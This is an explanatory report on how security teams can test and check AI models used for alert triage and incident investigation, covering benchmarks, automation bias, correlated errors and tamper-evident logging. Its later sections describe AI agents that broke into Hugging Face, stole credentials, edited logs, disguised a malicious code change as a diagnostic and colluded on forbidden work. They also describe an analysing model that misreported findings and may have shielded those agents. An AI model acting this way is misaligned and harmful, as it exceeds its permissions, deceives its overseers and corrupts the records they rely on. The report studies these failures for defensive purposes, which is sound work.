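A benchmark is a fixed collection of cases with known answers, so people can use it to compare models without staging their own attacks. The rates it produces depend heavily on how its designers count.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues introduced AuditBench, a set of 51 scenarios made of operating-system logs, in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026). They recorded 25 scenarios on their own Windows and Linux machines and took 26 from OpTC, a public dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Attacks appear in 36 scenarios, and the other 15 contain only harmless activity. Five of those 15 are false alarms raised by another detector.

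The models had four tasks. One was *classification*, which means deciding whether an alert is a real attack. The other three were to find *persistence* (a change that lets the attacker back in later), *lateral movement* (a move to another machine) and *exfiltration* (the theft of data). Because the logs were long, the researchers cut them into pieces, usually of 400 lines in a compact format, and gave each model one piece at a time. The model rated each suspicious activity low, medium or high, and only a high rating counted as a flag.

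These are the classification results for the compact format:

| Model | Attacks caught, own recordings | Harmless pieces flagged, own recordings | Attacks caught, OpTC | Harmless pieces flagged, OpTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 (14%) | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |
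| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |

Four of the five models caught every attack, but the scoring was lenient. Anand and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any piece of its log, even one unrelated to the attack. In the harmless scenarios, they counted each flagged piece as a separate false alarm.

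This rule makes it easy to catch attacks by flagging almost everything. In the researchers' own recordings, four of the five attack logs took up 4 to 13 pieces each, and the fifth took up one. A program that flagged 86 per cent of pieces at random would have about an 86 per cent chance of catching all five attacks. The two Gemini models' perfect scores on these recordings are therefore no evidence that they can tell an attack from ordinary activity. GPT-5's result on OpTC is much more convincing, because a program that flagged 8 per cent of pieces at random would catch all five of those attacks only about once in 200 attempts.

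The rule also makes false alarms look rarer than they would if each harmless recording counted once. One harmless OpTC recording covers a single minute and fills 28 pieces. If a model had an 8 per cent chance of flagging each piece, independently of the others, it would flag at least one piece in about 91 per cent of 28-piece recordings. Even if each of the SOC's 10,000 daily alerts needed only one piece, an 8 per cent false positive rate would produce about 800 false alarms a day, and just over 1 per cent of flags would be right.

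The small number of attacks is another weakness, because a model that catches 10 out of 10 could still have a true detection rate as low as about 72 per cent.

The models missed attacks much more often when searching for lateral movement. The OpTC recordings contained 19 such moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most, 7, but also reported 30 that weren't real. GPT-5 found one and reported three false ones. The researchers give Gemini 2.5 Flash a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent because they divide its 30 errors by 61,121 log lines, but an analyst who followed up its 37 reports would find about four out of five of them wrong. The models did better on exfiltration: all five found both thefts in OpTC, and the two GPT-5 models did so without a false alarm.

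When the researchers made the models more sensitive by also counting medium ratings as flags, most caught few or no additional attacks and raised more false alarms. A revised prompt greatly improved Llama 4's classification but made Gemini 2.5 Flash's worse. The researchers had refined the revised prompts partly by studying errors on their own recordings, so results on those recordings may slightly overstate performance.

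In 18 of the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared, the models relied heavily on the name of a file, program or task. For example, they took a scheduled task named "clear_logs" as a sign that someone was hiding evidence. A firm whose administrators choose names like that would have a higher rate of false alarms than the benchmark measured. Four of the 19 involved activity that could also worry a human analyst, such as switching off system integrity checks, although DARPA had labelled the recordings harmless.

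All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also leaves out much of what a SOC faces. It assumes that another tool has already raised an alert, so it doesn't cover attacks that never trigger one. Its longest scenario lasts 36 minutes, and none of its attackers try to deceive the AI.

ExCyTIn-Bench, as Anand and colleagues describe it, gives a model access to a database of logs from Microsoft services and asks detailed questions about an incident. The model has to write its own queries to find the relevant records, whereas AuditBench supplies the log. This is closer to an investigator's work, and a model that reads logs well may still fail by searching in the wrong place. But the questions are about a known incident, so the score doesn't measure how many real attacks the model would dismiss among a SOC's daily alerts.

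Benchmarks are most useful for deciding which models to try. A team then has to measure the detection rate with its own logs, prompt and settings.

### How Hugging Face's detection performed

Summaries of Hugging Face's July timeline agree that its system failed to treat the attack as urgent, but disagree on whether the system had first connected the signals. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says the company lost time because of the missed escalation and, like Kaspersky's analysis, treats the correlation as sound. According to noze, the signals were never connected while the attack was running.

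Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure credited correlation with flagging the compromise, which fits the account from ZenML and Kaspersky better than the one from noze. Correlation could have flagged the attack without getting anyone to respond quickly. The noze account could also fit if the correlation came very late. All three summarise the same timeline, so the agreement between ZenML and Kaspersky doesn't establish that their account is right.

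In the table of failed steps, this was at least a failure of escalation. A count of attacks that the AI flagged would probably include the intrusion as a success, but a count of those that reached a person in time might not. The delay mattered because the agents worked fast. Kaspersky says they gained administrator rights at Hugging Face within 13 hours. According to noze's timeline, they took control of several internal clusters (groups of machines) at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, and their last recovered action came more than 39 hours later, after the security team had cut off network access.

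According to Kaspersky, the agents used a single key to register 181 devices on the company's network without triggering an alert. noze describes the 181 as devices already on the network that the agents could reach with the key. If Kaspersky is right, reviewing closed alerts could not have uncovered this step, but a staged attack that reused a key in the same way would have shown that it triggers no alert.

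The intrusion also shows why a SOC should count attacks rather than individual actions. Investigators grouped the roughly 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 related clusters, all part of one attack. Hugging Face says, in a passage reposted by skybrian, that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. If each action counted separately, a detector could score very well by flagging thousands of failed attempts while missing the few that succeeded.

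A single incident isn't enough to estimate what share of attacks Hugging Face misses, but it suggests that a seeded test should measure the time from the attacker's first action until a person begins to respond, not until the AI flags the attack. If agents can gain administrator rights in 13 hours, a team that allows itself until the next working day to respond would count some attacks as caught even though the attacker already controlled the network.

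## Getting a second opinion from people and other models

A SOC that knows its AI misses some attacks can have a person or another system check the AI's verdicts. The check helps only with attacks that the second reviewer doesn't also miss.

Suppose the Paris firm's triage agent closes the alert about the Singapore login with a note that the clerk was probably using a VPN. An analyst who reads only the note can tell that this is plausible, but not whether it is true. To check, the analyst needs the login records, the addresses of the firm's VPN and the mailbox settings, where the new forwarding rule appears. As with sampled alerts, the analyst should record a verdict before seeing the agent's. The analyst also needs enough time to open the records and the authority to lock the account without first persuading a manager.

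### How analysts use language models at work

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) followed 45 analysts at the security company eSentire from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. Roughly 31 per cent were about commands, usually what a command did. Another 22 per cent were requests for help with writing, and 11 per cent were about code. Only about 4 per cent were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts used the model to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves.

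However, the study recorded the analysts' questions without checking whether the model's answers or the decisions that followed were accurate. The model's explanations often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an explanation that left out the harmful part of a command could mislead an analyst who never asked for a verdict. The analysts were also volunteers using a model with no access to the SOC's systems. A triage agent that attaches a verdict to every alert has more opportunity to influence analysts.

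*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working SOC. The paper warns that analysts who used the companion were "not independent evaluators" of its accuracy, because its reasoning influenced them. High agreement between analysts and their AI is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The paper suggests hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets.

Practitioners share the concern. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. As they delegated more to the models, they worried less about false alarms and more about missed attacks. The interviewers presented five risks to everyone, including over-reliance, so its prominence in the answers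 may partly reflect the questions.

### What happens when the AI's verdict is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it. Bono (2025) measured it in an experiment with 167 professional security analysts, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, and the experiment tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees.

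Each analyst classified 25 real emails. A control group of 52 worked without AI, and 56 others saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. A third group of 59 received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that AI had sorted them. The agent had classified all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue that showed verdicts. One malicious email carried a "not malicious" verdict with a believable reason, and one harmless email carried a "malicious" verdict.

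| Email and AI verdict | What the table counts | Saw the verdict | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI wrong | Analysts who missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI right | Analysts who called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, AI right | Analysts who caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, AI wrong | Analysts who called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

A false "not malicious" verdict raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 1,000 experiments. The last two differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The analysts relied on the AI mainly when its verdict called for no action.

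Part of the 29 points may come from the order of the emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts reached the planted miss late in the queue, after the emails that the agent had flagged, while the control group reached it at a random point. Bono's comparison of misses leaves out the third group, which could have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. The planted errors were also on emails that the agent had classified correctly. Emails that fool an AI are probably harder for people too, so analysts working alone might miss more than 17 per cent of them.

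Bono concludes that analysts needn't review the emails that the agent calls harmless, since they will mostly agree with it. The figures also support having analysts review those emails without seeing the agent's verdict. If an agent misses 200 of 1,000 malicious emails and nobody reviews the emails it closes, all 200 stay missed. At the rates in the experiment, analysts would miss 92 of the 200 if they saw the agent's verdicts and 34 if they didn't. But analysts who didn't see the verdicts also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of harmless emails, compared with 14 per cent for those who did. A SOC might therefore use blind review for a small number of important alerts, and show analysts the AI's reasons only after they record their own verdict.

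The first verdict needs to stay on record, because people sometimes abandon a correct one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting an error 29 times and giving up a correct judgement 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 of 560). The 560 assessments include some in which the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher when it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make the experts give up correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

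*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing their usual work. Bono's result is harder to explain this way, since the participants were security analysts who earned more for accurate work. Training may still help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US military academy at West Point had about 60 per cent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, though the true reduction could be from about 20 to 80 per cent.

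People can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but background information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions, yet treated them as independent of their own observations. An analyst who reads the same login record as the AI can similarly mistake their agreement for two independent pieces of evidence. The analyst would add more by finding information the AI lacks, such as the clerk's travel plans.

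The design of the review screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident predictions. Reopening an alert should therefore take no more clicks than closing it, and the screen should hide both the AI's verdict and its confidence. The order of the queue can also reveal the verdict.

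A SOC can test its reviewers by attaching false "harmless" verdicts to staged attacks and counting how many of the attacks the reviewers catch. If they catch far fewer than colleagues who can't see the verdicts, the review adds less protection than it appears to.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so different models can learn the same false associations. That may be why the same suspicious-looking names misled most of the models in AuditBench. Two vendors may also adapt the same base model, and both products can inherit that model's weaknesses. Two models that read the same log platform will both lack any record that never reached it.

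*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

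Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. The best models from two developers may therefore be less independent than buyers might expect. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

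A SOC can't use the 60 per cent figure directly, because when the only verdicts are "harmless" and "intrusion", two models that both miss an attack must give the same wrong answer. The SOC needs to know how often the models miss the same attacks.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure closer to this. For 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong, counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, and corrected for chance. They then tried to predict these shared errors from the models' ordinary writing. Their method compresses two responses together. If the combined file is barely larger than one response compressed alone, the two share many patterns. They repeat this with the characters scrambled to remove similarity that comes only from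 using the same characters equally often.

The pairs with the least similar patterns scored 0.086 for shared errors, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the responses showed no such trend. The link between similar patterns and shared errors was weak, though it went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. None of the benchmarks involved security logs. The method could help a team choose models to try, but it can't show that two models will catch different attacks.

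An attacker can also deliberately cause several models to make the same mistake. Li and colleagues found that some hostile text worked on several of the models they tested as judges, and that no model family was robust to every attack. A second model that reads the same planted text is therefore a poor defence unless the team has tested both models against prompt injection.

### How many attacks two systems miss together

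Suppose two systems each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and the SOC investigates whenever either one raises a flag. The SOC then misses an attack only when both systems miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of attacks.

The *correlation* between their misses is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the systems miss exactly the same attacks. For two systems with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation of *r*, the joint miss rate is:

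*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. When the first system misses an attack, the second also misses it 55 per cent of the time, instead of the 10 per cent expected if the two were independent. In a SOC that faces 10 attacks a day, one system would miss about 365 a year. Adding an independent system would cut that to about 37, but adding one with a correlation of 0.5 would cut it only to about 200.

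The team can estimate the overlap with seeded attacks by recording both systems' verdicts on each one. Here are invented results for 200 attacks:

| | Second system catches it | Second system misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system catches it | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| First system misses it | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Each system missed 20 attacks, or 10 per cent. If their misses were independent, both systems would have missed about 2 of the same attacks, but they missed 11, or 5.5 per cent. To find the correlation, the team subtracts the 1 per cent expected by chance from this joint miss rate and divides by *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is each system's miss rate. This gives (0.055 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.5. The 95 per cent interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 3 to 10 per cent. A test with only 50 attacks would do little to distinguish independence from a correlation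 of 0.5, because one or two joint misses would be compatible with either.

Two systems that share no training or design can still tend to miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose each system misses 4 of 160 easy attacks and 16 of 40 hard ones. If their misses are independent within each group, they would be expected to miss about 6 or 7 of the same attacks. If each instead had a 10% chance of missing any attack, independently of the other, the expected number would be only 2. The team should therefore look at joint misses by technique. If most involve mail-forwarding rules, a detection rule for that technique would probably help more than a third model.

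How the SOC combines the verdicts matters just as much. If it investigates only when both systems flag an alert, two independent systems would miss 19 per cent of attacks, almost twice as many as one alone. Investigating when either system flags an alert avoids that increase but adds false alarms. With 9,990 harmless alerts a day and a false positive rate of 1 per cent for each system, a second independent system would add about 99 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they would take about eight hours to check.

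### Choosing the second reviewer

| Second opinion | What it may share with the first AI | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | Training data, base model, log and any hostile text in it | Computing time or a fee for every alert |
| A fixed rule | The log | An engineer's time to write and update it |
| A different data source | Little, if the records arrive by a separate route | Collection, storage and someone or something to read it |
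| An analyst who hasn't seen the verdict | The log, and sometimes the same wrong assumptions | About five minutes per alert |
| An outside firm | The log, unless the firm collects its own evidence | Fees, delay and access to confidential records |

The cheapest first step for the Paris firm is the narrow rule on impossible journeys and new forwarding settings. The rule can read the forwarding settings directly from the mail server, which also covers a gap in the log platform. The firm's analysts can then spend their time on alerts where a mistake would do serious harm. An outside firm is too slow for daily triage, but it could recheck a sample of closed alerts every few months or examine a serious incident in which the firm's own staff might have made mistakes.

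Another language model is the only option in the table that can interpret free text in thousands of alerts a day at a tolerable cost. It is worth adding if it catches many of the seeded attacks that the first model misses. It should come from a different provider, so that one outage doesn't stop both, and preferably not from a company whose own systems are under investigation.

### When the opinions differ

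In the Paris case, suppose the triage agent calls the Singapore login harmless and the narrow rule fires. The firm could handle the disagreement in this order:

1. Save both verdicts, with the time and the records behind each.
2. Limit the damage with a step that is easy to undo. Here, that means ending the account's sessions and suspending the forwarding rule.
3. Give the original records to an analyst who has seen neither verdict. The analyst writes down a verdict and the fact on which it most depends, such as whether the Singapore address belongs to the clerk's VPN.
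4. Check that fact against a source that neither reviewer used. A colleague could phone the clerk on the number in the personnel file. An email would be a mistake, because the thief may be reading the mailbox.
5. Have a named person decide by a deadline, perhaps 30 minutes. If the evidence is still unclear, the alert stays open and the precautions stay in place.
6. Once the truth is known, record which reviewer was wrong and why.

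A majority vote would be a poor substitute for these steps, because three models with the same blind spot would outvote the one rule that caught the attack. The decision should depend on evidence from the records, including when an analyst wants to change a first verdict from "intrusion" to "harmless" after reading the AI's reasons. An analyst who disagrees with the AI shouldn't have to write a longer justification than one who agrees.

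### Fitting review into the working day

One objection to human review is that people can't keep up with the alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day. Fuchs cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace, and adds that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Reading all 10,000 daily alerts in the earlier example would take more than 100 analysts.

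The team can instead sort the AI's decisions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it.

| AI decision | Harm if wrong | Can the team undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a machine or revoke a shared key | High | No, or only slowly | An analyst decides beforehand |
| Close an alert about an administrator or a new forwarding rule | High | Only until the attacker moves on | Blind review within the hour |
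| Lock an ordinary account | Usually low | Yes | Review within a few hours |
| Close any other alert | Usually low | Yes, while the records last | Random sample |

Suppose a day brings 10 decisions of the first kind, at 15 minutes each, and 200 closed alerts of the second. Analysts also review all 109 alerts that the AI flagged. If each of the 309 alerts takes five minutes, the total is about 28 hours, or three and a half analyst shifts, not counting the random sample. A smaller team could review fewer alerts from the second group, but it should record which ones it has stopped reviewing.

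This leaves most closed alerts unread, so some attacks will still get through. A fixed list of accounts and actions should determine each alert's group, since an AI that wrongly judges an attack harmless may also underestimate its consequences. Attackers can also start with an unimportant account and move to a more powerful one. When a later alert puts an account in a higher group, the earlier closed alerts about that account should return to the queue with the new alert.

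## Protecting the records and checking an AI's account of an attack

Once the Paris firm knows that the Singapore login was an intrusion, it has to find out what the thief did next. An AI can write an account of this in minutes, but if the thief has altered the records or some are missing, the account will be wrong however well the AI reads them. The firm therefore has to protect the records before it can check the AI's account.

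### Copies out of the attacker's reach

An intruder who controls a machine can usually edit or delete its logs. The standard protection is to have each machine send its records within seconds to a separate store that blocks changes and deletions until a set period has passed. If the Paris firm copied its logs only at midnight, a thief who took over a server at 03:12 would have almost 21 hours to edit or delete the evidence before the next copy.

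The record store needs its own administrator account, separate from the company sign-in that the thief has already got through. The monitored machines should only be able to add records, and the AI only needs to read them. The firm should also log the AI's own work, including the model version, the data it received and the queries it ran. Separate software should write this log, because a faulty or altered AI may misreport what it did.

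Some evidence from the July attack survived better than the rest. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over its package server, it took the server offline and preserved its storage. Agents in the later tests often edited the logs they could reach on their own machines. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), those edits did not affect the transcripts that investigators examined, because a different mechanism had recorded the transcripts.

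The agents' messages to one another were less secure. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines running the package server, where the messages were stored. OpenAI copied the messages from that server on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered them but could not rule it out. Continuously copying the messages to a separate store would have removed most of that doubt.

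A store that nobody can erase also keeps data the firm would rather not keep, such as personal data and passwords typed into the wrong box. *aiAuthZ* (2026) offers a partial solution, as part of a system for controlling what AI agents may do. The system encrypts the contents of each record and deletes them after a set time, but keeps its decision and a fingerprint of the contents, so an auditor can still confirm that the event took place.

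### Comparing sources

An attacker who has altered one log may not be able to reach another that recorded the same event. The Paris firm has at least four sources for the night of the theft:

| Source | What it would show | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's laptop | Programs and files used there | Anyone who controls the laptop |
| Network flow records | Which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents | Anyone who controls the network equipment |
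| Sign-in provider's log | The Singapore login and the second factor | The provider |
| Mail provider's log | Messages opened and rules created | The provider |

If the laptop was asleep at 03:12, the lack of activity in its logs supports the view that the thief used another computer. The investigator should first check that the clocks agree by comparing the times that two sources recorded for the same event. A clock that is ten minutes slow can make a forwarding rule seem older than the login used to create it.

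Network flow records are particularly good for testing a claim that something did not happen. The agents read an internal database at Hugging Face, but according to noze, the flow records ruled out a bulk copy. Hugging Face also compared its published software images with their expected fingerprints and found no changes. An AI's report that it found no sign of theft or tampering would have been much weaker evidence.

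A reconstruction based only on the victim's logs can miss part of the damage, because the other side of a connection may hold further records. noze's summary of what Hugging Face had confirmed by late July lists five datasets of test solutions and the database. OpenAI's August report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

### Exposing later changes with hashes

A *hash chain* links each record in a log to the one before it. Here is a chain of three records, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

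| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:12 login from Singapore | 0000 | a31f |
| 2 | 03:19 new forwarding rule | a31f | 77c2 |
| 3 | 03:25 sign-out | 77c2 | e908 |

The software computes each record's hash from its contents, its number and the previous record's hash. If the thief rewrites record 2 to hide the forwarding rule, its hash changes, perhaps to 5b40. Record 3 still contains the old hash, 77c2, so a program that recomputes the chain from the start will find the mismatch.

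A thief who controls the whole log can recompute every hash after the change and leave a chain that looks intact. Its last hash will no longer be e908, but as *aiAuthZ* points out, the change is detectable only if someone has kept the original last hash elsewhere. The firm should send the latest hash to an outside store every minute or so. If it does this only on the hour, the thief can rewrite everything since 03:00 without causing a mismatch. The hash can't restore the missing text, so the firm still needs the copies.

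It matters who runs the outside store. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log that can only grow still requires trust in its operator if the same organisation controls everything around it. A company that wants to convince outsiders could deposit its hashes with an independent timestamping service.

Checking a chain means recomputing all of it. A *Merkle tree* lets someone check a single record without seeing the others. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains at the top. With eight records, an auditor who has the top hash can check record 3 with only three more hashes: that of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3, then combines the result with each of these in turn, hashing each time. The final result should match the top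 hash.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. An insurer could therefore confirm that the record of the Singapore login was in the log without reading anyone else's logins.

Neither structure is new. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash-linked timestamps to Haber and Stornetta, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with a way to protect entries written before a break-in even when they stay on the compromised machine. Merkle trees already support Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) explains that these logs can also prove that a newer version extends an older one, which would expose an operator who showed different histories to different people.

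### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software first recorded, even if it was wrong. If a program falsely records at 03:19 that no forwarding rule exists, the chain will preserve that error. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, states that the system guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but not that every event reaches it.

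*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. With so few cases, the outside log's true detection rate could be as low as about 90 per cent.

The paper also explains why clearing a suspect is harder than convicting one. A single authentic record can prove that an agent did something forbidden, but records supplied by the party under examination can't prove that nothing forbidden happened, because that party could leave out an action without changing any other entry.

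The Paris firm can detect some gaps by having each machine number its records and send one every minute, even when nothing has happened. A missing number or a minute without a record then needs an explanation. This won't reveal an event that the machine never recorded, so the firm still needs a second source.

### How investigators used AI to study the July agents

After the attack on Hugging Face, two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove confidential material from the report.

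The investigators had two main collections of evidence. The first was a copy of the place where the agents left messages. It had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files. The second collection was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Many ran to millions of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

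The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and these often managed other agents. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of free model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

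Hugging Face worked from records of the agents' actions and believed that they had broken in to steal the test solutions, according to its summary on Schneier's blog. The METR and Redwood investigators could also read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, and they concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Their account has better evidence for motive, but it depends more on an AI's reading of long and obscure texts.

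### What the analysing model got wrong

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Neither error required deceit by an attacker, and a reader who saw only the finished chart or list would have had little reason to doubt what it showed.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, labeled to look like a harmless diagnostic test. The analysis agent never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern because other agents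 had approved the change.

METR says it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to the investigators or deliberately misled them. The model had knowingly cooperated with other agents on forbidden work during the attack, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them. The investigators noticed no specific lie but were not confident they would have caught one. The bias they did find could have come from the model's tendency to accept whatever explanation a text gives.

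Agents had altered records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts used as evidence, but the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

A search could also return false examples or miss real ones. One search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were genuine. Reading those ten exposed the false ones but couldn't reveal any real ones the search had missed. The finding that no agent tried to warn anyone therefore depends on how well the model searched the remaining transcripts.

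### What their checks could establish

The investigators first tested whether they had the right transcripts. During their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only 3 of the 15 to a transcript. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced 6, so most of the relevant activity was still missing. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

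With the larger set, the investigators drew another 100 messages. For 93 of them, an analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message. For 6 more, it found only the agent responsible or a script that agent had written. It could not trace the last one.

METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That fits the sample's best estimate of 99 per cent, but the sample alone supports only a lower limit of about 95 per cent. Even if all 100 had been traceable to an agent, the true failure rate could have been about 3 per cent (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), and with one failure that limit rises to about 4.7 per cent. The share traceable to an exact action was lower, at 93 per cent (interval about 86 to 97), because many transcripts had lost some of their contents.

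This check measures how complete the transcripts are. It can't show that the AI understood the messages, and it can't reveal conversations elsewhere, because every message in the sample came from the one board. The AI also did the tracing, but that matters less here than in a summary, because a person can open the message and the action and see whether they match.

As another check, the investigators estimated when each action happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent had seen a clock and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 12:00 and later 12:10, with nine steps in between, they would place the fifth step at 12:05.

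To test the method, they repeatedly hid one known time and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was wrong by about nine hours. Most of the tests were easy, however, because known times tend to occur close together.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The method's estimates were within a few seconds for the ten actions at moments when an agent had seen a clock, and within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. Ten accurate estimates are still consistent with larger errors in up to about 26 per cent of similar cases. The 139,000 tests are precise but overrepresent the easy parts of the transcripts. The 20 exact times are a small sample, but they provide a check from a separate source. Together, the two sets of results justify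 an hour-by-hour timeline, but they can't establish which of two actions a minute apart came first.

The investigators also read many messages and excerpts themselves. Reading a passage can show that an agent wrote certain words and what they meant in context, but it can't show much about how common such passages were, because an analysis agent had usually picked them out. Some passages were chosen at random, which gave the investigators a limited view of what the AI had passed over.

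### Why they didn't read everything

METR defends the use of AI by saying that a similar investigation by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. A rough calculation supports this. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, they would contain about 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 60 years to read them, while the three investigators had a combined 18 working days.

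Reading the messages would have been a smaller task. At ten seconds each, one person could have read the roughly 63,000 that were not files in about 22 working days. But METR found many of them hard to understand without the surrounding transcripts, so reading them all would not have replaced the AI's work.

The volume of records justifies using an AI to search them, but it doesn't justify believing the AI's claims without checking them. Checking a claim usually takes far less time than finding it. METR says it is less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

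### A procedure for checking the account

Suppose the Paris firm's AI reads 60,000 records from the weekend of the theft and writes an account with 40 factual claims. Before the AI starts, an analyst saves a copy of the records in the protected store, notes the copy's fingerprint and gives the AI a second copy. The analyst also lists the sources in the copy and the period each covers. A short program counts the records from each source by hour, which reveals any empty hours before anyone draws conclusions from them.

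The AI must then tie every claim to a record by giving its number and the exact words it relies on. A program can confirm that the record exists and contains those words, which catches invented evidence. A person has to judge whether the words support the claim. Four of the 40 might look like this:

| Claim in the AI's account | Evidence it gives | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
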